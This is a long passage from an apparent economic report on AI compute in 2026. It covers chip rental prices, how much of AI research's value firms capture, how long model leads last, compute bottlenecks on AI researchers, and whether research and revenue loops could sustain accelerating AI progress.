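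The owner also has to do the research itself for this to work. Suppose instead that a landlord owns all 100 units, only rents them out, and charges every tenant the same price p. Customers rent 100/p units and research bidders rent 300/p − 1, so its revenue is 400 − p. It therefore earns most at the lowest price at which its 100 units can meet demand, which is 3.96. In this example, a monopoly landlord would produce the same outcome as a competitive market.

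The example also treats the value of research as separate from sales, which makes cutting customers' supply of AI labour look more profitable than it is. Much of the payoff from AI research comes from selling better AI labour later. A firm that has driven its customers to a competitor, or back to human staff, might have fewer buyers for its improved system.

### Who collects the gain

Suppose a customer would pay up to $10 for a piece of work, and the chip time for it costs $1 to supply. Most of the remaining $9 goes to whoever controls what the others can't easily get elsewhere.

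If chips are scarce and many developers have similar models, the developers bid against each other for chips until the rent approaches $10, and the chip owner takes nearly all the gain. If chips are plentiful but only one developer has a model that can do the work, the rent stays near $1 and the developer charges close to $10. If customers can choose from many good models and developers can choose from many chips, the price falls toward $1 and customers keep the $9 gain. When chips and models are both scarce, the split depends on bargaining, and a developer that owns its data centres gets both the chip owner's share and the developer's.

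A long lease can shift the scarcity gain from the chips' legal owner to the developer leasing them. If the developer signed at $1 and the market rent is now $8, the owner gets only $1. The developer's opportunity cost of using the chips for research is still $8 if it's allowed to sublet them.

### What chips rent for in 2026

Rents rose for most of the year. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* reports that the middle half of one-year H100 contracts cost between $1.45 and $1.95 an hour per chip in October 2025, and between $2.10 and $2.70 by April 2026. By then, on-demand chips had been sold out since February. SemiAnalysis attributed the surge to customers, whose spending raised Anthropic's annualised revenue from $9 billion to over $25 billion in a quarter, and to AI companies spending newly raised capital.

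OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described the opportunity cost the company faced when she said it was making "very tough trades" because it didn't have enough compute (quoted by the investor Tunguz, 2026).

Newer chips became more expensive to rent too. Ornn, which tracks rental deals, put Nvidia's B200 at $8.92 an hour in early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier, according to *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026). SemiAnalysis measured a smaller rise, from $5.52 to $6.62. Ornn's current price is about a third higher than SemiAnalysis's for the same chip, so using a single price in the examples is a simplification.

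Rents depend partly on contract length. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what AI companies pay for a megawatt of data-centre capacity. On contracts of three to six months, CoreWeave earned about $40 million per megawatt a year. On five-year contracts, the figure was $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Building a megawatt of capacity costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years, excluding running costs.

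So tenants on short contracts were paying about four times the cost of building, which is a fairly direct measure of scarcity. Builders accepted lower rents on five-year contracts, which suggests they didn't expect the scarcity to last, though they may also have accepted less in exchange for a guaranteed income that lenders would trust. Microsoft pays the data-centre company IREN the lowest of those five-year rents. If Microsoft could relet that capacity at close to the short-term price, it would collect most of the gain from scarcity.

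Rents then started to fall in the autumn. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300, among Nvidia's best chips, dropped 10% in November, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report. For most of these contracts, it was the first monthly fall on record. SpaceX cut its price for smaller clusters of Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200 and B300, from around $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s, which SpaceX is now offering at about $5 an hour, about 23% below the market rate.

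Weaker demand may explain part of the fall in rental rates. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* raised the possibility that some developers had rented more than they could use. SemiAnalysis instead attributed the fall to new supply. Nvidia's partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity online, and new American export rules have left about 300 megawatts without its overseas customers. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short contracts.

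B200 rents are still well above their late-summer level, which fits better with the supply explanation. Even if every short-term rent fell by 35%, the size of SpaceX's largest cut, $40 million per megawatt would become $26 million, still more than twice the cost of building. Chips are still scarce, though less so than in October. At current rents, a cloud company recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026).

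The price of the work that AI models do, by contrast, has fallen. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, paid token use rose 79% while the average price fell 39%, so total spending grew by only 8% (EconoTimes, *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November*, 2026).

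This makes the constant spending in the 100-unit example seem more plausible. If the price cut had caused all of the extra use, e would be about 1.2. But a single month of data can't separate the effect of price from ordinary growth, and the average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. The data don't show how customers would respond to a steep price rise, which is what matters to an owner considering cutting their supply.

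Phillips concludes that AI companies' costs are above what they can charge and that the gap is growing. Rising chip rents and falling token prices aren't enough to show this, because better software and smaller models get more tokens out of each chip. Parekh reports that B200 rents rose 48% from late August while Anthropic's average token price fell 49%. To keep its margin over that period, a company renting at market prices would need about 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip-hour. That's a large gain for three months, but much of the fall in the average price probably came from customers moving to models that need less compute, since Anthropic's list price for its best model fell by only 20%.

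Late 2026 therefore looks closest to the case of scarce chips and increasingly plentiful models. Chip owners, and tenants with cheap old leases, collect most of the gain from scarcity. Customers collect the gain from competition between models, and developers that rent chips at current prices have their margins reduced. The best models are still partly an exception. Customers pay 80 times as much per token of output for Fable as for Luna, presumably because Fable's output is worth more to them.

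We can't tell from these rents how much of the demand comes from research. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded to the November figures by describing two separate markets, with rents still rising for large clusters with fast connections and falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips. This would fit strong demand from companies building new models, since large training runs need big, well-connected clusters. But SpaceX rents out large clusters, so Musk has an interest in people believing that they're getting more expensive.

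SpaceX is also looking for chips to rent. According to 凤凰网, Musk wants to use rented GB300 chips to answer requests to Grok, the company's AI model, so that all the capacity SpaceX hasn't leased out at its Colossus 2 data centre can go to training. Renting lets SpaceX train more without taking compute away from its own customers. It can pay the market price for chips that another company might have used to serve customers, which makes sense only if it expects the extra training to be worth at least that much.

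## What AI research earns for the firm that pays for it

Nobody outside SpaceX can check whether its extra training will earn more than the rent, but economists have studied what research in general earns for the firms that pay for it. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used this work in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), which argues that most AI labour will go to ordinary jobs. They were replying to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all put scientific research at the forefront when describing what AI would do for the world.

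### The case for ordinary work

From 1988 to 2022, labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. About 0.8 points of that came from growth in total factor productivity, which is what remains after economists account for extra labour and capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics credits privately funded research and development (R&D) with only 0.2 points. Much less is spent on publicly funded R&D, but its benefits spread further, so Erdil and Barnett credit it with another 0.2 points. R&D therefore explains about 20% of the growth in labour productivity. Additional capital explains about half, and better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

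American spending follows a similar pattern. The country invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, and spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. Erdil and Barnett concluded that anyone who wants to create economic value should automate what the economy now pays most for, which is ordinary work.

They also argued that most of the benefit from R&D goes to people other than the firm that paid for it, which weakens the firm's reason to put AI systems on research. They expected AI companies to earn more from agents that can browse the web, operate commercial software and do office jobs than from "Nobel Laureate"-level models that help scientists. They didn't think AI research was an exception, partly because it needs both ideas and compute for experiments.

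### Averages and the next unit

The 0.2 points are an average over 34 years in which all the researchers were human. A firm deciding what to do with one more unit of AI labour needs to know what that unit would add, which can be much more or much less than the average. For example, a firm won't do a project that would cost $1 million in salaries and earn $300,000, but it will if AI labour cuts the cost to $100,000. The historical average doesn't include such projects. Cheap AI labour also makes additional ordinary work worth doing, so this alone doesn't favour research.

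Erdil and Barnett's figures imply that a dollar spent on R&D labour adds about four times as much to output as a dollar spent on labour in general. Labour's elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1%, is about 0.6, and they put R&D's at roughly a fifth of that, or 0.12. But 1% more labour costs about 20 times as much as 1% more R&D labour, so the comparison for equal spending is 0.12 against 0.6/20, or 0.03. This somewhat overstates the return on R&D labour, because R&D's elasticity also reflects spending on laboratories and equipment.

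Suppose these elasticities stay constant as AI labour grows, and that AI can do either kind of work. A planner who wanted to maximise output would aim for five units of ordinary labour per unit of R&D labour, compared with 20 today. All the early AI labour would go to R&D, until it equalled about 14% of the existing workforce. After that, five sixths of any further AI labour would go to ordinary work. So Erdil and Barnett are probably right about a very large AI workforce, but their figures imply the opposite for a small one.

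They considered the objection that the data understate R&D. They calculated that even if R&D explained all growth in total factor productivity, its elasticity would be around 0.3, half of labour's. The planner would then still put only a third of all labour into R&D. These estimates are for R&D as a whole, and their article has no comparable estimate for AI research, which is a small part of it.

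One reader who commented on *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* on the forum LessWrong thought that the historical record mostly reflects the limits of human researchers. The reader noted that people can hold about ten things in mind and do a few hours of hard thinking a day, and that it takes 28 years to raise a scientist. That is a fair reason to expect AI research to do better than the average, although workers in other fields, such as accountants, also get tired. The reader's case is strongest where very few people can do the research, because AI labour would then relieve a shortage that firms can't fix by spending more money.

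The same reader argued that paying an AI researcher to automate one narrow task wastes money that could help create 100,000 artificial researchers, who could automate 100,000 tasks. If the effort to create them is likely to succeed, this is a good reason for society to do that research first. An investor would also want to know who will own the 100,000 researchers and how soon a competitor will have equivalent ones.

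Another reader asked whether curing all disease and solving energy wouldn't be worth more than automating jobs. Barnett replied that technological progress depends not only on R&D but also on infrastructure, tools and ordinary labour, which are needed to run experiments and spread the results. He restated the claim in terms of elasticities, saying that automating R&D alone would raise output by significantly less than automating labour broadly. He accepted that AI will eventually match or exceed people at virtually everything, but didn't see how this made the thesis wrong.

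Barnett's reply makes the claim clearer, but the claim is about total output, regardless of who receives it. Other critics pointed out that a cancer cure is worth far more to patients than it adds to measured output, and that a government might want AI research for military advantage even if ordinary automation would make the country richer. A profit-seeking compute owner cares about these benefits only to the extent that somebody pays for them.

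### What the firm keeps

The capture share is the fraction of an innovation's total value that the firm keeps as profit. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004) gives the lowest well-known estimate, finding that innovators kept about 2.2% of the benefit from technological advances between 1948 and 2001.

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, gets there in two steps. In an innovation's first year, the innovator keeps a fraction α of the savings it brings, and customers get the rest through lower prices. Imitation and better products then erode the innovator's part at a rate λ. If r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of the economy, the share of all present and future benefits that the innovator keeps is

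α × (r − g)/(r − g + λ)

Nordhaus estimated α at around 7% from how American profit margins moved with productivity. He took λ to be 20% a year, based partly on how long firms keep renewing patents, and used 10% for r and 3% for g. These rounded values give 1.8%, close to the published figure.

Nordhaus counts only profit above a normal return on the investment, so his estimate can't be used directly as the capture share for a firm deciding whether to do research. Suppose a firm spends $10 million on research and gets back $11 million in present value, while society as a whole, including the firm, gains $60 million. The research is profitable, and the firm keeps $11 million of the $60 million, or 18%. Nordhaus's method subtracts the cost from both amounts, which gives $1 million of $50 million, or 2%.

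Other economists compare how much a little extra R&D returns to society and to the firm, which is closer to what the firm needs to know. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, used changes in American tax incentives to isolate the effect of R&D, and found gross social returns at least twice as high as private ones. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from three to four.

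*Fact of the Week* (2018), from the Washington think tank ITIF, interprets the latest ratio as four fifths for society and one fifth for the firm. If the return to society already includes the firm's own, the firm's share is a quarter. That share fits Erdil and Barnett's figures very well. A firm that keeps a quarter of the value sees an R&D elasticity of 0.03 instead of 0.12. This is one twentieth of labour's elasticity, which matches the 20-to-one split in US spending on labour. The figures are too rough for an exact match to mean much, but they suggest that firms' small share of the value can explain why they leave so much worthwhile research undone.

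In the earlier economy with 100 units of compute, bidders expected research to earn them 300 ln(1 + T). Suppose that is instead its value to everybody, and that the firm paying for the research keeps a fifth. The 300 becomes 60, and the market settles where

60/(1 + T) = 100/(100 − T)

If firms keep 80% less from their research, research gets about 37 units instead of 75, and customers get 63 instead of 25. The price falls from 3.96 to about 1.6. Research falls only by half because firms drop the least valuable experiments first.

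| Share of the value the firm earns | Units for research | Units for customers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 5.3 | 94.7 | 1.06 |
| One fifth | 36.9 | 63.1 | 1.58 |
| One quarter | 42.3 | 57.7 | 1.73 |
| One half | 59.6 | 40.4 | 2.48 |
| All of it | 74.7 | 25.3 | 3.96 |
| One and a half times | 81.6 | 18.4 | 5.45 |

### Profit taken from rivals

The case in the last row of the table can arise because a firm can earn more from an innovation than the innovation is worth to everyone combined. Suppose two AI developers each do 500 million tasks a year, charging $1 a task and spending 50 cents to run it. One improves its model so that every task is worth two cents more to the customer, and keeps its price the same. A tenth of the rival's customers switch. The developer now earns an extra $25 million a year, all of which the rival loses, while customers gain about $11 million. The developer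 would therefore pay up to $25 million a year for research worth about $11 million a year to everyone combined.

The firm's rival has the same incentive to invest in research. If the rival catches up, the two firms split the customers evenly again, both have paid for the research, and only the customers are better off. Either firm would still have been worse off if it alone had stopped doing research.

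Bloom and colleagues found this effect, which economists call business stealing, among American firms, but it was smaller than the benefit firms get from each other's discoveries. The balance may be different in frontier AI, where a few companies sell similar products and many customers can switch by changing a line of code. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, Dwarkesh Patel remarked that the three leading companies "keep rotating around the podium every few months". Each change in the lead probably shifts some revenue between them without adding much to the total.

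Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from how quickly cheap models catch up that a company would struggle to keep an advantage with a fixed level of capability, so it has to keep developing better models or compete on something else, such as how well its product fits into customers' other software. The return on research therefore includes the sales the company would otherwise lose. If a developer has $30 billion in annual sales and would lose a third of them once its model was no longer among the best, the research that keeps it there protects $10 billion a year in revenue, though the improvements might be worth much less than that to the world.

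Erdil and Barnett are right that firms give away much of the value of their research. The biggest gap in their argument about incentives is that firms also compete for existing sales, and this competition can use a great deal of compute.

### What makes a discovery hard to keep

A developer keeps the largest share of the gains from research that lowers its own running costs. By Nordhaus's approximation, an innovation is worth α (the share of the gains the innovator keeps) times the percentage improvement times the value of output, so the same discovery is worth more to a firm with more sales. A method that cuts the compute per request by 10% saves $2 billion a year for a developer that spends $20 billion on serving customers, and $100 million for one that spends $1 billion. Customers see the same answers, so rivals can't learn the method by using the product. Until rivals discover it themselves,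 nothing forces the developer to pass the savings on to customers.

A new capability is harder for a firm to keep to itself. Selling it shows rivals that it is possible, so they don't have to spend money finding out. They can also use distillation, training their own model on the answers of the better one. Keeping methods secret doesn't prevent this, since the answers are what the developer sells. If a rival then publishes its model's weights, any cloud company can offer a similar model for little more than the cost of the chips.

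Researchers also take what they know to their next employer. Patel suggested poaching, rumours and reverse engineering as possible reasons why no AI company has kept a long lead, but wasn't sure which mattered. Google was far ahead in 2017, and OpenAI seemed far ahead a few years later.

### How long a lead lasts

Researchers have mostly measured the lead of closed models over open-weight ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag was six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the older model.

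Leads seem to be longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months in working out how to put together IKEA furniture. Britain's AI institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

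Epoch AI gave two reasons why its four-month estimate might be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, particularly for people who keep using them on new kinds of problems. So the lead that customers would pay for is probably longer than four months. But the lead over other closed models, which compete for the same customers, is often shorter.

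The price of matching an old model also falls quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise this work in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* and give an example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents.

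Earlier estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which token prices at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. In another, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. The price of a given developer's product may therefore not fall 13-fold in a year, but even the slowest of these rates would cut it by more than two thirds.

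Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that the fall in price makes open models less of a threat than they appear, because the frontier companies' own models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of capability. This helps those companies keep their customers, but it does less for their profits on older capabilities, since competition makes them pass on much of the saving.

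Nordhaus's formula implies that short leads could greatly reduce the return on research. If a developer's advantage from a discovery halves every four months, the decay rate, λ, is about 2.1 a year, ten times the rate Nordhaus assumed. Even a developer that kept the entire benefit at first would end up with only about 3% of a benefit that lasted for ever.

AI methods rarely last that long. If newer ones also halve the benefit to everybody each year, the developer's share rises to 27%, but its profit falls from the equivalent of about five and a half months of benefits at their initial rate to about four, because there is less to share. The discovery would have to start out worth about $215 million to $285 million a year to justify spending $100 million.

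The share of research's value that a firm captures is thus a poor guide to profit unless the total value is also known. A developer needs research to pay back quickly, so a saving it can apply to all its chips next week looks much better than a product that will take a year to sell. Comparisons with the average American firm are largely inconclusive for the same reason. AI developers probably lose their advantages faster, but they can also put a discovery to use faster than a drug company or a carmaker.

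### Research first, or ordinary jobs?

Erdil and Barnett also predicted that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could take over research. They looked at 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judged that six required only abstract reasoning. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The tasks that required more than reasoning included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning studies. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work needed a physical presence or complex use of a computer. They reasoned that by the time AI could do all that, it would already have replaced people in many jobs that are more routine.

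This argument applies poorly to AI research, because the experiments run on computers and don't require physical work such as preparing tissue samples. Critics added that AI researchers' high salaries make them an obvious target for automation, that few regulations require a human to do the work, and that one good idea can make up for many failures. AI companies also know the job well and have years of their own records to train on. But AI researchers have to manage long projects and coordinate with other people, which Erdil and Barnett rightly counted as obstacles.

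By late 2026, AI had reached the top of at least one research field, mathematics. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous open problems. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and further proofs followed, some from Google.

Progress on ordinary work was less impressive. Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*). Since Epoch AI is a research group, some of those tasks may have been closer to research than to ordinary office work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, thought it "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work,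 because such models lack basic abilities to learn on the job. Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030.

This differs from the order of events that Erdil and Barnett described, in which waves of disruptive job automation come before any dramatic advance in research. It doesn't refute their narrower claim, because AI hasn't taken over either the whole of research or most ordinary jobs. They had also listed mathematical reasoning among the easiest tasks for AI. Their mistake was more in treating research as a job that AI must do completely before it matters much, when a system that can't run a whole project can still do the hardest part of it.

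Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has since changed his view somewhat. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also gives a 10–20% chance that AI systems improving their own software will set off an explosion of progress within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who argues the other side, puts that chance above 50%.

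But a kind of research isn't profitable just because it can be automated early. Anyone can read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic can't charge them for using it. Anything the company earned from the proof came indirectly, through the customers, investors and recruits it impressed.

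## How much progress extra AI researchers buy

Most AI research requires experiments, unlike a mathematical proof, which takes little besides thought and a computer to check it. These experiments can last for weeks and run on the same chips as the AI researchers. If a thousand AI researchers already have more good ideas than the chips can test, another thousand will mostly add ideas that have to wait. A profit-seeking owner would then rent the extra researchers to customers, even if research as a whole is very profitable. But if extra researchers can keep finding useful work that needs few chips, the owner has a reason to keep adding them.

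### When chips hold the researchers back

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula from economics to AI research. Let L be research labour and K experimental compute, each as a multiple of today's amount. If both have equal weight, research output is

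(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ is the elasticity. Below one, the scarcer input holds back output. Above one, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At exactly one, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

Suppose σ is 0.7 and a company gets 900 times the research labour but no extra experimental compute. Then ρ is about −0.43, and 900^ρ is about 0.054. Output is (0.5 + 0.027)^−2.33, or about 4.5 times its original level. Adding more researchers only shrinks the 0.027 toward zero, so output cannot exceed 0.5^−2.33, or about 5 times its original level.

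| Research labour, as a multiple of today's | Output if σ is 0.7 | Output if σ is 1 | Output if σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 10 | 30 |
| 900 | 4.5 | 30 | 240 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Doubling the number of researchers has nearly the same effect in all three columns, so a company's experience with its first AI researchers is a poor guide to what a hundred times as many would do.

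Suppose a research team's normal yearly output is worth $1 billion to the company, and renting out enough AI labour to match the team could earn $10 million a year. The company should add AI researchers until another team's worth of them raises yearly output by only 1% of the original amount, or $10 million. If σ is 0.7, that point comes at about 53 times the original research labour, and if σ is 1, at 2,500 times. If σ is 2, another team's worth always adds more than a quarter of the original output, so the company would keep all its AI labour in research until the rent rose or further progress became less valuable.

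The company can also buy more compute for experiments. Suppose it starts by spending equally on researchers and experiments, and AI then makes research labour 900 times cheaper. With an elasticity (σ) of 0.7, the cheapest way to do any given amount of research is to spend about 11% of the budget on researchers and the rest on experiments. So a low elasticity is a reason to rent out AI workers, but not to give up the compute used for experiments. To maximise profit, the company could move compute into AI research while renting out most of its AI labour to customers.

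### What lab records and lab researchers suggest

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. A company that can easily swap staff for compute should buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheap compared with staff. On this basis they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute very good substitutes.

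They then counted experiments near the size of the company's latest model, instead of raw compute. Compute was getting cheaper, but models were growing so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments.

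The same 27 observations therefore support opposite answers, depending on what counts as the second input. It seems reasonable that bigger models need bigger experiments, which favours the version with the low elasticity. But that version has worse data, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed.

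Even the ratio for OpenAI is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about a tenth of the company's research and development compute in 2024. That would make the ratio nine to one instead of one to three, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of training. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and some of their wage data comes from job advertisements.

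The elasticity strongly affects whether progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware. If it is below one, this can happen in their model only if past discoveries make new ones so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a fixed human staff. They consider that fairly implausible. If it is above one, acceleration is possible. Shulman's 2008 equation left out experiments, which amounts to assuming that they never slow research.

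Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that their company replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, giving it 900 times the research labour. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would have extra compute to run on.

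The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster. In the formula with equal weights, a twofold gain from 900 times the labour implies an elasticity of 0.5, and a twentyfold gain implies 0.93. This translation is rough because the researchers were estimating progress over several years with growing compute, but the whole range is below one.

Most of the researchers thought the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said their field already had a backlog of work waiting for compute. Others expected AI researchers to get more out of the same chips by avoiding subtle bugs, stopping unpromising runs early and choosing better experiments. Small experiments would benefit most, because writing the code for them often costs more than running it. But some methods work only at a large scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback,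 which might help GPT-3 or GPT-4 but not GPT-2.

The five respondents came from Forethought's own professional networks, so the sample is small and biased. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. They also answered before AI agents did much research. But their reasons are more useful than their numbers. One predicted that a company short of compute would probably put some of its AI agents on paid work to buy more compute, which bears directly on this report's main question.

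### The research loop

A later study looks at the same problem through recent measurements of AI systems. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in people or chips. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. This loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration if

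return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues put it at one, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and estimate the last term at 6.5 from the historical relation between a model's score and its training compute. To meet the condition, each extra point must then raise research effort by about 15%.

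For example, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the score. For the next tripling to come as quickly, those seven points have to triple research effort, so each point has to raise it by roughly 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from Sonnet's time found no clear productivity gain for engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported getting four times as much done with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so the loop was still too weak to sustain acceleration.

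Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a July 2026 note listed in the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa argues that the gain for an individual researcher is above twofold. He starts from the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day. A twofold gain would give only about 4% a point. People's work is also only one input to research. If it accounts for a third of the cost, making people four times as productive raises total research effort about 1.6-fold, or 3% a point.

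But 9% is an average over a period when AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last nine of the 16 points, the recent figure would be at the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because the estimates they list have algorithms becoming between 2.5 and ten times as efficient each year, at frontier scale or for the whole process of building a model. The threshold rises to 18% with the lowest estimate and drops to 7% with the highest, in which case a gain of 9% would be enough. The conclusion that acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends heavily on which efficiency estimate is right.

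Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities speed up further AI research. An AI system might quickly get better at speeding up training code, where a test shows at once whether a change worked, but improve slowly at managing a construction project. Its owner would then have cheaper models but not necessarily a much better product. The saving might still justify the research, but the owner couldn't expect sales to grow as fast as the system's scores on research benchmarks.

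Even narrow progress can come in short bursts. Suppose training a model takes two processes that use 50 units of compute each, and AI researchers cut one of them to 1 unit. The total falls from 100 units to 51. Further work on that process can save at most one more unit, so progress stalls until the AI researchers can improve the other one. Some tasks also have a natural limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast.

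### Sales that pay for experiments

Renting out AI labour can also speed up research, as in Shulman's 2008 plan, because the revenue pays for more compute. Better models earn more, and the company can spend the money on training, experiments and more AI researchers, which lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this revenue loop alongside the research loop. The revenue loop can work through the whole economy or inside one company, and it relieves the shortage of experimental compute that extra researchers can't fix.

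Selling AI labour gets the owner more experiments only when the labour earns more than the rent on the chip it runs on, perhaps because rivals have no model as good. If the chip rents for $4 an hour and the labour earns $10, each hour of sales pays for two and a half hours of experiments. Once competition pushes the price of the labour down to $4, an hour of sales pays for only one hour of experiments, and the owner could simply use the chip for an experiment instead.

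Cunningham and colleagues leave a full estimate of the revenue loop for later, but their figures allow a rough one. If compute grows in proportion to revenue, the loop would sustain itself when each point of capability raised revenue by about 15%. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. If better models explain all the revenue growth, each point has raised revenue by about 8%.

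Each loop falls below the threshold of one on its own, but their strengths add up. At 9% a point (8.7% before rounding), the research loop has a strength of 0.56 (0.087 × 6.5), and the revenue loop has a strength of about 0.51. The total is 1.07, just above the threshold, even without counting the extra experiments that the revenue would fund. If better models explain only half of revenue growth, the total falls to about 0.8.

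These inputs are too uncertain for 1.07 to count as evidence that acceleration has begun. The research figure uses the staff's fourfold gain, and the revenue figure doesn't account for marketing or falling prices. AI companies also get much of their money from investors, whose spending depends on expected sales. If every company buys more chips, chip rents rise, so a given amount of revenue buys fewer experiments. But leaving out sales could easily make the combined loop look weaker than it is.

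The revenue loop is also slower, because data centres take much longer to build than better software takes to install. An owner seeking profit might therefore rent AI workers to customers early on, when it needs money for compute, and still do as much research later.

### Enough copies, and enough tasks they can do

Both the elasticity formula and the research loop treat research effort as a single quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that enough weak researchers would then be equivalent to one outstanding researcher. For example, some number of first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

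Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of compute gets done on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the company ends up with an enormous number of AI researchers waiting for humans to do the remaining tasks. Improving only capability spreads the same AI workforce over more and more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware requires both to improve quickly.

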